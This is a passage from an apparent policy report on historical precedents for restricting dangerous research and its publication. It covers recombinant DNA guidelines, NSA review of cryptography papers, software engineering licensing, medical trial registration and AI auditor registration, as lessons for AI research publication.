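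NIH funded most recombinant DNA research in the United States, and scientists were already used to guidance from its committees. Biologists who did not want to annoy their main funder had a reason to wait even before NIH had written any rules, but the threat to grants explains obedience to the Guidelines better than it explains the pause. Fear of legislation also explains the obedience better, because most of the bills came two or three years after the letter. Cook-Deegan thinks scientists held back at first because they were worried about the hazard, and only later because a breach might damage public trust and bring stricter controls.

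The biologists were also protecting themselves, because the people in the laboratory would probably be the first infected if a dangerous bacterium escaped. An AI researcher who publishes a better method for faking voices runs no comparable risk.

The pause was also short and had a planned end, since Berg's committee had asked for a meeting within months. Cook-Deegan suspects that more people would have broken the rules if NIH had made them more burdensome or refused to change them. The scientific rewards were clearly enormous, and the danger looked smaller every year.

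Molecular biology got binding rules even though nobody licensed its researchers and no accident had happened. This suggests that neither a licensing board nor a disaster has to come first, at least for rules about experiments. The case is weaker evidence that a field can overcome the rewards for publishing first. A biologist who waited seven months risked being beaten to a result, but the letter asked rivals to wait too, and everyone could publish afterwards.

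### What the critics objected to

Critics saw Asilomar as an effort by scientists to protect their own freedom. The participants were mostly molecular biologists, with a few lawyers and 16 reporters. The reporters agreed not to file stories until the meeting was over. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that NIH could not fairly regulate research that it also funded. Fredrickson did prefer guidelines to laws, partly because scientists would accept them more easily. The one bill his staff drafted was mainly meant to stop cities and states from making their own rules.

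The charge is less convincing against NIH than against Asilomar. Before issuing the Guidelines, NIH consulted advisers on law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment, and it adopted tougher rules than the scientists had suggested. It later published the record of its deliberations and added more non-scientists to the committee. Fredrickson at first had doubts about the extra lay members but came to think they had calmed the politics.

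The scientists had also concentrated on accidents. The Asilomar statement covers escaped bacteria and infected workers in detail but does not mention anyone making a weapon on purpose. In June 1982 the NIH committee considered adding a ban on using recombinant DNA for biological weapons but decided against it because the 1972 treaty on biological weapons already covered such work. The Soviet Union had signed that treaty but was secretly running a large weapons programme. Deliberate misuse became central only in later American rules on dangerous pathogen research.

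### Mirror life and the Asilomar AI Principles

Fifty years after Berg's letter, biologists again warned against work that some of them had hoped to do. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, and life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Nobody can make one yet. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024) presented the warning in *Science* that December, alongside a long technical report. Two of the paper's 38 authors later wrote in Think Global Health that such bacteria might evade much of the human immune system and that scientists could build them within 10 to 30 years.

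The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria wanted researchers not to build them and funders not to pay for attempts. As in 1974, they were trying to stop an experiment and were willing to discuss the danger in print. Giving up something that is at least a decade away is also easier for a scientist than stopping an experiment that is ready to start. *Planetary Protection & Biosafety* mentions follow-up meetings on the findings and prevention, including one at the National University of Singapore. UNESCO's bioethics committee has since recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror life, but the committee cannot punish anyone who ignores the recommendation. Funders could enforce a moratorium by making grants depend on compliance, as NIH did for gene splicing, though funders in many countries would have to agree.

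AI researchers borrowed Asilomar's name and location. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, held a conference there, where participants agreed on 23 principles for AI. Thousands of people have signed them. The principles include cooperation between teams to avoid cutting corners on safety, and trust and transparency among researchers. None of the principles specifies when a researcher should withhold a result.

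No agency like NIH was ready to turn the 2017 conference's principles into conditions for funding. Companies were paying for much of the most advanced AI research, so a company that ignored the principles had no grant to lose. The principles would also have been hard to apply. An inspector can easily check whether a P4 laboratory has an airlock, but nobody had specified how much cooperation on safety was enough.

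## Cryptography: voluntary review of papers and the legal protection of publishing, 1977–2000

The American rules on gene splicing left scientists free to publish, but in cryptography, the design of codes that keep messages private, officials tried to oversee the papers themselves. In the late 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which decodes foreign messages for the United States government and protects the government's own, looked for a way to check academic work on codes before publication. Researchers agreed only to a voluntary review, which lasted about a decade. This is the closest precedent from computing for a rule on AI papers.

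### Why the NSA feared open research

Until the 1970s governments did nearly all the serious work on codes. Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages safely first had to share a key, a secret value that both scrambled and unscrambled the messages. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a method that removed this need, called public-key cryptography. Each person has a public key, which anyone can use to scramble a message to them, and a private key, which unscrambles it.

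A year later Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) designed a working system, RSA, which relies on multiplication being easier to do than to reverse. A person can multiply 89 by 97 in seconds to get 8,633, but finding the two numbers from 8,633 takes longer. With primes of a hundred digits each, no computer of the time could find them from their product. *Scientific American* described the system in August 1977, and Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014) reports that 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the full paper.

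*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein 1982), written for the National Academies, gives several reasons why the NSA worried about publication. Foreign governments might adopt codes that the NSA could not break. They might learn that their existing codes were weak and replace them. Published theory might also help them attack American codes, which stayed in use for decades. In 1982 some American equipment dated from shortly after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing codes to last until 2030.

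The NSA could also point to past American codebreaking successes. Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, credits American codebreakers with the advantage that won the Battle of Midway and with learning Soviet negotiating positions during the 1972 arms talks. But the NSA had difficulty proving that a particular paper would do harm, because the proof might reveal whose messages the agency was reading.

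### The Meyer letter and the secrecy orders

In July 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, received a letter from a member named Joseph Meyer. The society was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University with several papers on codes, and Meyer warned that publishing such work could break the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the licensing rules for arms exports, which also covered military codes. On his reading, printing an article that foreigners could read might count as exporting arms. He gave only his home address, but reporters at *Science* discovered that he worked for the National Security Agency (NSA). Admiral Bobby Inman, who had just become the agency's director, denied that it was behind the letter, and a Senate committee concluded that Meyer had acted on his own.

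Hellman, who was due to speak at the symposium with two graduate students, asked Stanford's lawyer what to do. The lawyer thought publication was legal but could not rule out a prosecution. Hellman recalled the lawyer promising that Stanford would defend him but adding that "we can't go to jail for you." The lawyer advised against letting the students speak, since a long court case would be harder on them and the university might struggle to justify paying their legal costs. On 10 October the students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, stood on the stage while Hellman presented their work. The government took no action. Meyer's letter had no legal force, and although it changed who gave the talks, none were cancelled.

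In October 1977, the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device developed by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later, the Patent Office ordered him to keep it secret under a 1951 law that lets the government keep inventions secret. He risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he disclosed the device's principles to anyone except federal agents. The office did not explain its reasons, set an end date or tell him how to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell.

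Both orders caused an outcry in the press, and the government lifted them within months, Davida's in June 1978 and the engineers' in October. The 1951 law was binding, but it affected only people who applied for a patent. A mathematician who sent the same idea straight to a journal would not have come to the Patent Office's attention.

### Grants as a means of control

The NSA also tried to influence cryptography through research grants, as NIH had done with gene splicing. Most academic work on codes depended on grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF). Pierce writes that in 1975 the NSA claimed exclusive authority to fund cryptology and tried to stop the NSF's grants. Wallerstein says only that a grant holder asked whether the NSA had such authority. The NSF's lawyers found no basis for the authority. In 1977 an NSF officer agreed to send grant proposals to the NSA for comment,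 but the foundation kept the final decision and refused to accept objections without reasons.

Reviewing proposals was a poor way to spot dangerous results. The NSA had approved the grant that Rivest used to develop RSA. According to an internal NSA history quoted in Stanford Magazine, the proposal's wording "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat".

In 1980 Inman told the NSF that publishing the probable results of new projects by Rivest and Adleman would seriously harm national security, and he invited both men to discuss NSA support. Adleman feared that the agency would classify his work. The NSF funded him in December on condition that he report any results that might need classifying and withhold them for up to sixty days while officials checked. MIT, where Rivest worked, already sent the NSA its cryptography papers when it sent them to other experts for comment. It objected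 to the wording of the NSF's condition and negotiated different terms before Rivest's grant went through in September 1981.

### The Public Cryptography Study Group

Inman first had his lawyers draft a bill that would have let a government board restrict sensitive work on codes for up to five years, with prison for violations, but Congress showed no interest. He also visited Berkeley and Stanford, where he learned that the academics wanted to protect commercial computers, a problem the NSA had hardly considered. In a 1979 speech he warned that uncontrolled publication posed a serious danger and asked for talks.

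The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 with NSF money. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. The group had not sought security clearances, so it had to accept the NSA's claim of danger as a working assumption. The members also thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary system.

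Under the plan they recommended in 1981, authors could send manuscripts to the NSA and to a journal at the same time, so that the review would not delay publication. The NSA would return them promptly with any proposed changes, cuts or delays, and explain its reasons as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals would have to take part or accept the result.

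Even Hellman voted for the plan. Davida cast the only vote against it and wrote a dissent opposing any restraint. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real code systems. He also feared that the NSA would use a voluntary system, and the group's report, to argue for a compulsory one. His fear was reasonable, because the NSA had already proposed a law that would have made it a crime to publish certain work without a licence, but no compulsory system followed.

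By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found security problems in two. According to Wallerstein, the agency and the authors settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction, though he does not describe what changed in the papers. Two years later Pierce wrote, quoting a 1982 book about the NSA, that researchers had "all but officially ignored" the plan. Wallerstein put the field's output at fewer than 100 papers a year, so a total of 46 suggests more cooperation than Pierce described. MIT was already sending its papers, and both accounts could be right if a few institutions sent most of the 46.

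The NSA was not satisfied either. It worried that a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough could get out while the agency and the journal were both reviewing it, and it expected this danger to grow as more people entered the field. Inman later recalled that the review "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography multiplied. MDWiki's *George Davida* cites an August 1989 *New York Times* report about a paper on codes that was released despite government objections. By then the review had been running for most of a decade, and the NSA still had no way to punish an author who disagreed with it.

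### Why control failed

Wallerstein thought cryptography was unusually easy to oversee. It had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and few of their papers threatened the NSA's work. The agency had the expertise to judge the papers. American physicists had similar advantages in 1940, when their voluntary review worked, but they were preparing for war and had no customers waiting for their results.

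Cryptography research that worried the NSA could also protect bank transfers. Pierce cites an estimate that American banks were moving about $400 billion a day by computer. Walling, Parker and Wood (1981), in *Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography*, a study for the Commerce Department, also expected private needs for privacy and security to grow. Once companies wanted cryptography for ordinary business, keeping it secret would harm their customers.

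US controls also did little to stop research abroad. In 2000 the US government chose a design by two Belgian cryptographers, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, as its new encryption standard. They could have published it even if every American author had complied with review.

The NSA shifted its efforts to areas where it had more power, including government standards. In the 1970s it tried to persuade IBM to use a 48-bit key instead of a 64-bit one in the Data Encryption Standard, which many banks later adopted. The two settled on 56 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so trying every 64-bit key would have taken 256 times as long as trying every 56-bit key. In 1979 Inman called the claim that the NSA had weakened the standard "totally false". Stanford Magazine concludes from documents declassified since then that his statements were misleading at best. The episode gives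 researchers a reason to be wary of review by an agency that also benefits from weak codes.

In April 1993 the White House announced a voluntary scheme for encrypting telephone calls while still meeting the needs of law enforcement, according to USACM (1994), a panel of the Association for Computing Machinery. Official agents would hold copies of the keys. The government had long since lost the argument over papers and was now trying to influence which products people used.

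### Were the academics right?

Hellman made the academics' case in a 1977 memo to Stanford's lawyer. He accepted that secrecy about codes had helped the Allies in the Second World War, but argued that computers had changed this. Poor commercial codes, he argued, would expose people to theft and perhaps even mass surveillance, and so threaten domestic security. The National Academies' 1982 study of scientific secrecy concluded more broadly that "security through secrecy" would chill research and eventually weaken American technology enough to harm national security, according to the Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

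Inman has since come to agree with much of this. He told Stanford Magazine that foreign governments adopted the new codes more slowly than he had feared, so the damage was smaller. Asked what he would do now, he said he would want to know how quickly researchers could make good encryption available to companies as well as the government. He had in mind the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter jet. His account is good evidence because it goes against his earlier position, but outsiders cannot check how much foreign traffic the NSA could no longer read.

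Hellman regrets his motives, though he still thinks he would have done most of what he did. He remembers deciding in the heat of the dispute to forget what was right, because he would never have more influence on society. He later saw a documentary about the atomic bomb and recognised the same habit in physicists who had decided what they wanted to do and then found reasons for it. Hellman was right about commercial encryption, but a researcher with the same ambitions and a more dangerous result could have argued just as confidently for publishing.

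The academics' success is also a weak argument for publishing everything in AI. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* points out that openness works well for software flaws partly because programmers can often write a fix within weeks and send it to users automatically. Publishing public-key cryptography was even easier to defend, because the published method was itself the protection. A paper on voice cloning does not protect people whose voices someone might copy, unless it also leads to a reliable detector.

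### What American law allows

A prior restraint is a government order that stops publication in advance. American courts presume that such orders violate the First Amendment, which protects speech and the press. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The 1979 order against *The Progressive* was an exception, based on the secrecy rules of the Atomic Energy Act.

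In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the president's science adviser that the arms regulations were unconstitutional where they required private scientists to get approval before disclosing ideas about codes. The memo was not binding, and officials kept using the regulations as a threat. Pierce notes that in August 1982 they forced organisers to drop more than 100 unclassified papers from an optical engineering conference in San Diego. Legal doubt may be enough to silence people who cannot afford to challenge the regulations in court.

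The government has more power to restrict publication by people who have agreed to restrictions. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for review. The ruling does little to help the government restrict researchers who never worked for it.

In September 1985 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. It covers federally funded fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Under the directive, such research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, agencies have to classify the work through the normal procedure, and they should decide whether that is necessary before awarding the grant.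 This left little room for informal conditions on unclassified research.

*Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, an editorial in *Physics Today*, welcomed the directive, which scientists had fought hard to get. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that the directive contained a loophole. The text allows restrictions under "applicable U.S. Statutes", and export controls are based on statutes.

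The export rules for dual-use technology exclude information that is already public or that researchers intend to publish. An American computer scientist therefore doesn't need an export licence to post a paper that anyone in the world can read. In the 1990s officials treated printed computer code as published information but the same code on a disk as a munition. An American publisher exported the source code of PGP, an encryption program, as printed books, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

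Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish the code with a paper explaining it. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence, and officials classed his work as a munition. He sued in 1995. Officials then said they had no objection to the paper but continued to claim control over the code.

In 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code is speech and that the arms regulations were an unconstitutional prior restraint, because they set no firm deadline for licensing decisions and did not guarantee prompt review by a court. After President Clinton moved most encryption exports to the Commerce Department, she ruled against its rules as well. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld her decision by two votes to one.

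The Ninth Circuit then withdrew that opinion so that a larger group of its judges could rehear *Bernstein v. United States*. In January 2000 the government relaxed its rules to let people post encryption source code online after notifying officials, and the rehearing never took place. The best-known ruling in Bernstein's favour is therefore not a binding precedent. Another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but it left open whether the licensing rules were lawful.

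### What still protects AI papers

The presumption against prior restraint is the strongest of these protections because Congress cannot repeal it by statute. A law that made every AI author submit papers to an official would probably fail in court. A narrower law might survive if it defined the dangerous results tightly, set short deadlines and required the government to justify each refusal to a judge, though for AI the definition would be the hardest part to write. Pierce thought the arms regulations unconstitutional but believed that Congress could write a limited review system for cryptography.

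The other protections depend more on the current administration. Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities* describes NSDD-189 as still current, and the Defense Department has reaffirmed it for research done under contract, according to AAU's *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*. But a president could replace the directive, and it applies only to federally funded work, so it doesn't protect AI research that a company funds itself.

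The exclusion for published information covers companies only for what they publish. Model weights that a company keeps private fall outside it. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Homeland Security News Wire, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department briefly required export licences for two Anthropic models in June 2026. Bernstein's argument might not protect weights either, because nobody can read billions of numbers the way programmers read and discuss source code.

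The export rules also give universities a reason to refuse publication review. According to Mondaq, research generally keeps its exemption only if researchers accept no security or commercial restrictions on it. An AI group that let a government sponsor block its papers could need a licence to share the work with a foreign student in its own laboratory.

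## Licensing software engineers, and the medical journals' rule on trial registration

The National Security Agency could advise cryptographers about their papers but could not punish those who ignored its advice. A licensing board can punish the people it licenses, and some people blame the absence of one for AI's lack of binding publication rules. Computing societies argued over licensing software engineers in the 1990s, and very few people applied for the licence that eventually resulted. Medicine has strict licences, but the rule that got researchers to register their drug trials came from journal editors.

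### What a licence does

In the United States, each state licenses its own doctors, electricians, barbers and engineers. Nancy Leveson and John Knight chaired a task force on licensing for the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), one of the two main societies for computing professionals. Their paper *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* explains how someone becomes a Professional Engineer. Under the model law that the engineers' national society recommends, an applicant must earn an accredited four-year degree, pass an eight-hour examination on the basics of engineering, work for four years, pass a second examination and collect recommendations from licensed engineers. The state then registers the engineer, and can fine engineers or revoke their licences for taking on work beyond their competence.

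Engineers need a licence only to sell their services directly to the public or to sign designs that go to a state agency for approval. If fifty engineers design a bridge, only the one who signs the drawings needs a licence. Nearly all states exempt engineers who work for a company or the federal government. In 2001, about 40% of civil engineers but only 10% of electrical engineers were licensed.

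### Texas and the ACM

In 1993 the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, the two main computing societies, began working together to make software engineering a recognised profession. Their committees drafted a code of ethics, worked on a curriculum and tried to define what every software engineer should know. The societies had not settled whether software engineers should need a licence.

Since 1937 Texas had reserved the professional title "engineer" for licence holders, and by the 1990s companies were granting titles such as "Microsoft Certified System Engineer". In June 1998 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers voted to license software engineers, making Texas the first state to do so. There was no examination in the subject, but people with at least 12 or 16 years' experience, depending on their degree, could get a licence without one. In May 2002 the board's website listed 44 licensed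 software engineers.

The Texas board had asked both societies to help write an examination. The ACM appointed a panel to study the matter, and in May 1999 its governing Council voted against licensing. *Not Now, Not Like This*, which explained the decision to members, recounts that when the panel asked the Texas board why it wanted to license software engineers, the board's representatives answered, "To assure the public safety." The panel concluded that nobody knew how to write a test that would do this. Architects could check a design against building codes, but programmers had nothing similar. The Texas scheme also covered only consultants, so it would not apply to the employees who wrote software for aircraft or medical devices.

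Some Council members also feared that bodies funded by licence fees would try to take over a growing field. In Newfoundland, two engineering associations had sued a university for running a software engineering course outside its engineering college. A minority of the panel thought the ACM should help anyway, because the states would license software engineers with or without it. The majority replied that the ACM's help would make the public believe someone knew how to guarantee safe software. In June 2000 the ACM left the joint committee, which it thought had become too closely tied to licensing.

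Leveson and Knight added practical objections. The first examination covered thermodynamics and fluid mechanics, which few programmers need. Examiners usually took three years to update a test, and they had switched to multiple-choice questions because candidates had sued over marks lost on other kinds of question. It was also unclear who would need a licence, since someone who designs a spreadsheet is arguably writing software. American courts had refused to hear malpractice claims against software engineers partly because the profession was not licensed, so licensing would bring lawsuits and insurance. Leveson and Knight feared that juries and insurers would then decide what good engineering was.

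The ACM had an interest in the outcome, since its members would have paid the fees and faced the lawsuits. Its point about the examination is still hard to answer, and it applies even more to a licence for publishing AI research, because examiners would have to know which results were too dangerous to publish before they could test anyone.

### An examination with 81 candidates

The Computer Society and the Texas board carried on without the ACM. In 2006 Texas stopped licensing software engineers on experience alone, so applicants had to take an examination in another branch of engineering. From 2007 the two bodies campaigned with the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) and IEEE-USA for a software examination, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering* reported that ten state licensing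 boards wrote in support.

The software engineering licensing examination began in 2013 and drew 81 candidates in its first five sittings. In April 2017, 15 people took it for the first time, compared with 55 for naval architecture and marine engineering and 317 for chemical engineering. NCEES, the national council that sets engineering examinations, reviews any examination that draws fewer than 50 first-time candidates at two sittings in a row. In February 2018 its directors decided to end the software examination after April 2019. The sixth sitting, in April 2018, had 19 registrations.

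Tim Miller, who ran the examinations, told NSPE that it was hard to get people to take them when the state boards weren't regulating the profession. Laplante, Kalinowski and Thornton also note in *A Principles and Practices Exam Specification to Support Software Engineering Licensure* that many states exempt engineers who work for companies or the government. A programmer at a software company could therefore ignore the licence without losing anything. This history shows that few people will take a hard examination their job doesn't require, but it is little evidence of what a compulsory licence would have done, because no state tried one for programmers at companies.

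### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

By 2019 at least 84 public and private groups had published ethical principles for AI, many of them close to the four classic principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, gave four reasons for doubting that such principles could work as well in AI as in medicine.

1. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe the patient a legal duty. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient, and in a private company their main duty is to shareholders.
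2. Medicine has spent centuries working out how a good doctor behaves, often after scandals. Nazi experiments on prisoners led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947. The Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left men with syphilis untreated, led to a new law in 1974 and to the Belmont Report on research ethics in 1978.
3. Hospitals and medical societies have ethics committees and case precedents that turn a principle into a decision. AI developers had no proven way of doing this.
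4. A doctor who behaves badly enough can lose the right to practise. The ACM or the IEEE can only expel a member, who can go on writing software.

He also cited evidence that codes do little without penalties. One study found that the ACM's code of ethics had little effect on the everyday decisions of professional software engineers and students. A review of many studies found no discernible effect from simply having a code. Codes made a difference only where organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them.

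Mittelstadt proposed licensing developers of high-risk AI, perhaps starting with systems such as police facial recognition. He thought it odd that society licenses doctors but not the people who build systems to replace a doctor's judgement. But he did not expect licensing soon, because similar proposals for computing professionals had made little progress.

Mittelstadt's argument only partly supports the licensing explanation. He thinks AI developers lack a common aim and a long professional history, which a licensing board would not give them. He also wanted people to pay more attention to the ethics of companies, because employers limit what their developers can do. A licensed engineer could refuse to help release a dangerous model, but the company could give the job to someone else. And he was writing about how people build AI systems, not about what they publish.

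### Licences and publication

Professional licences mostly govern services to clients and rarely cover research papers. An engineer needs a licence to sign the drawings for a public bridge but not to publish an article on why bridges collapse. Medical boards deal mainly with how doctors treat patients. NIH could punish the UCLA physician Martin Cline because it controlled his grants. An American board that made its members submit papers for approval would probably also face the courts' presumption against prior restraint.

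Licences also belong to individuals, while a company often decides what happens to research it has paid for. In June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, accusing it of concealing unfavourable results from trials of its antidepressant Paxil in children and teenagers. The company denied wrongdoing and settled in August, agreeing to post summaries of its trials online. The doctors who ran such trials were licensed, but the company controlled the results, and medical boards had no power over the company.

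### The editors' ultimatum

Suppose a company tests a drug ten times and publishes only the two trials that went well. Doctors who read both will think the drug works. If the company has to list each trial in a public register before starting it, anyone can see that eight are missing. By 2004, researchers had been asking for such a register for decades.

Congress had already required some trials to be registered. A 1997 law directed NIH to set up a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, for trials of experimental treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases, as Public Citizen's *A Policy Study of Clinical Trial Registries and Results Databases* explains. Registering other trials was voluntary. The Food and Drug Administration checked the trials that fell under the law between May and July 2004. NIH had registered 95% of the trials it funded, but drug companies had registered only 66%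 of theirs, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Number of Clinical Trial Registrations Increases*.

On 8 September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, a small group that sets standards for medical publishing, announced that its journals would not consider unregistered trials. BioCentury's *Journals to require trial registration* (2004) counted 11 member journals. For a trial starting after 1 July 2005, researchers had to register by the time they enrolled the first patient. They had until 13 September 2005 to register trials already under way. The rule exempted early studies of a drug's toxicity or of how the body absorbs it. The registry had to belong to a non-profit body and be free for anyone to search, and at first only ClinicalTrials.gov qualified, according to *The ICMJE and URM*, an account of the committee's work.

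The editors' statement, *Clinical Trial Registration* (DeAngelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2004), began with the claim that people agree to take part in trials because they trust that it will help others. On this reasoning, a company that conceals a trial has wasted the risk its volunteers took.

*Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) compared the registry before and after the journal editors' deadline. The number of registered trials rose 73%, from 13,153 on 20 May to 22,714 on 11 October. Ganguli, in *A Question of Quality*, reported that universities rushed the most and that the number of organisations supplying data nearly tripled. The registry had begun to include international trials only in the autumn of 2004, which may explain some of the growth but would not explain why so many people registered just before the deadline. By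 2007 the registry held 36,249 trials from about 140 countries (Zarin, Ide and colleagues, 2007, *Issues in the registration of clinical trials*).

In *National registry has grown to near 30,000 studies*, Deborah Zarin, who worked on the registry, said that experts had long wanted registration, but the public did not understand why it mattered until the outcry over Paxil and the painkiller Vioxx. Even then, she said, the "avalanche" started only after the editors' announcement. Vioxx is unlikely to have prompted that announcement, because its maker withdrew the drug three weeks after it. The timing of the Paxil lawsuit fits, so this rule followed a scandal, unlike NIH's rules on gene splicing. A working registry and a long-standing proposal were also ready when the scandal broke.

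Many of the new entries were poor. Drug companies registered 2,670 trials between the two dates and left the main outcome blank in 24% of them. The main outcome is the result the researchers plan to use to judge the treatment. If a company doesn't name it in advance, it can wait for the data and pick whichever measure makes the drug look best. The editors later adopted a World Health Organization list of 20 items that each entry should contain.

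### Why researchers obeyed, and how much

The editors had no legal power over anyone, but they decided which papers their journals published. University scientists need papers in good journals to get promoted, and drug companies want them to persuade doctors. Competition to publish is one of the usual explanations for why AI has no binding rules, but here editors used it to enforce one. The leading journals also demanded registration together, which reduced each editor's risk of losing good papers to a competitor.

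The rule was also easy to follow. Researchers filled in a form before the trial, kept their claim to priority, and could publish everything afterwards. An editor could check compliance by comparing the registration date with the trial's start date, which is far easier than judging whether a machine-learning paper might help a criminal.

Medical journal editors could enforce trial registration by threatening to reject papers, because researchers wanted their work published. That penalty suited a rule that required disclosure. An AI conference could also threaten to reject a hazardous paper, but rejection would not remove the paper from arXiv.

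Even in medicine, editors have had limited success in getting researchers to register trials in advance. Blanco, Loder and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ*, followed 176 trials submitted to *The BMJ*, a leading medical journal, between 2019 and 2021 without proper advance registration. Researchers had registered 146 of them late, typically by about six months, had not registered 23 at all, and had put the other seven in registries the committee did not accept.

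*The BMJ* enforced the rule, but researchers published 155 of the 176 trials (88%) anyway, 96 of them in journals that claimed to follow the committee's recommendations. Only about a sixth of the published papers disclosed the problem. *The BMJ* also asked authors on its submission form whether they had registered in advance, and of the 72 late registrants who answered, 60 incorrectly said yes. Blanco and colleagues took the trials' starting dates from the manuscripts because other studies had found that researchers changed the dates in the registry to make late registrations look on time.

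Because Blanco and colleagues chose trials that editors had already flagged, these figures cannot show how common violations are. Other studies they cite suggest that compliance has improved but remains patchy. One review found that researchers had registered 3% of trials in advance in 2009 and 21% in 2013. A more recent study of Swiss trials put the share at 69%, though the two samples are not strictly comparable. An author who breaks the rule usually has to find another journal, and that journal may not check.

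Habibzadeh (2011), an editor, argued in *Clinical trial registration* that the rule defeats its own purpose. It is meant to get every trial reported, yet an editor who rejects an unregistered trial keeps one more result from readers. The objection is fair for a trial that has already finished. But the editors were mainly trying to influence researchers who had not started, and the threat of rejection works only if editors sometimes carry it out. The *BMJ* figures also suggest that rejection rarely keeps a trial unpublished for good, and therefore that researchers have less to fear from it than the editors hoped.

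### California's register of AI auditors

No state licenses AI researchers, but California has started to regulate a related occupation, AI auditing. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law requiring the state to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered" audit without registering. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) defines an auditor as a person or firm that assesses an AI system on behalf of someone else, and a covered audit as one that checks the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law.

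California's scheme for registering auditors has most of the parts of a licence. The state keeps the register, members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor after giving notice and a chance to fix the problem. Auditors who are not on the register cannot sell covered audits. But auditors do not have to pass an examination to join. They list any certifications they hold, describe their services in up to 500 words and submit their procedures, from which they may remove trade secrets. The website must state that California does not endorse anyone on the list.

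Auditors must be independent of the companies they check. They may not audit their own work or negotiate for a job with a client during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would have barred them from working for the client for 12 months afterwards, but legislators dropped that ban. Accountants who audit AI systems can follow their own profession's standards instead, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

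Newsom signed a companion law, SB 813, the same day. According to CIO Dive, it sets out how outside organisations can check whether AI systems comply with state law. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called the laws a first step towards a system with more required audits. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, predicted to MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

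A researcher who invents a training method, or who tests a company's model on their own initiative and posts the results, is not carrying out a covered audit and does not have to register. Auditors must give their reports to the company they audited, but the law does not require them to publish the findings.

An Illinois law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 comes closer to licensing AI development. According to DLA Piper (2026), frontier developers may not develop or run a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. The condition applies to companies, so a researcher who leaves one to work on smaller models can publish without filing anything.

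## The bird flu papers of 2011 and the rules that followed

In December 2011 a US advisory board wanted two leading journals to publish papers on bird flu without the details other scientists would need to repeat the work. This would have restricted information, whereas medical editors had threatened to reject papers in order to make more trial results public. The journals held the bird flu papers for months and then published both in full. Since then the US government has written several sets of rules for this kind of research, nearly all of which govern grants and experiments rather than publication.

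### Anthrax letters and an advisory board

In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI eventually blamed a microbiologist at an army laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. The attacker needed skill and a laboratory strain. Nobody has traced the attacks to a published paper, but they made officials look harder at what biologists were publishing. Earlier in 2001 an Australian team working on mouse contraception had reported accidentally making a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. In 2002 a team in New York State reported building poliovirus from its published genetic sequence.

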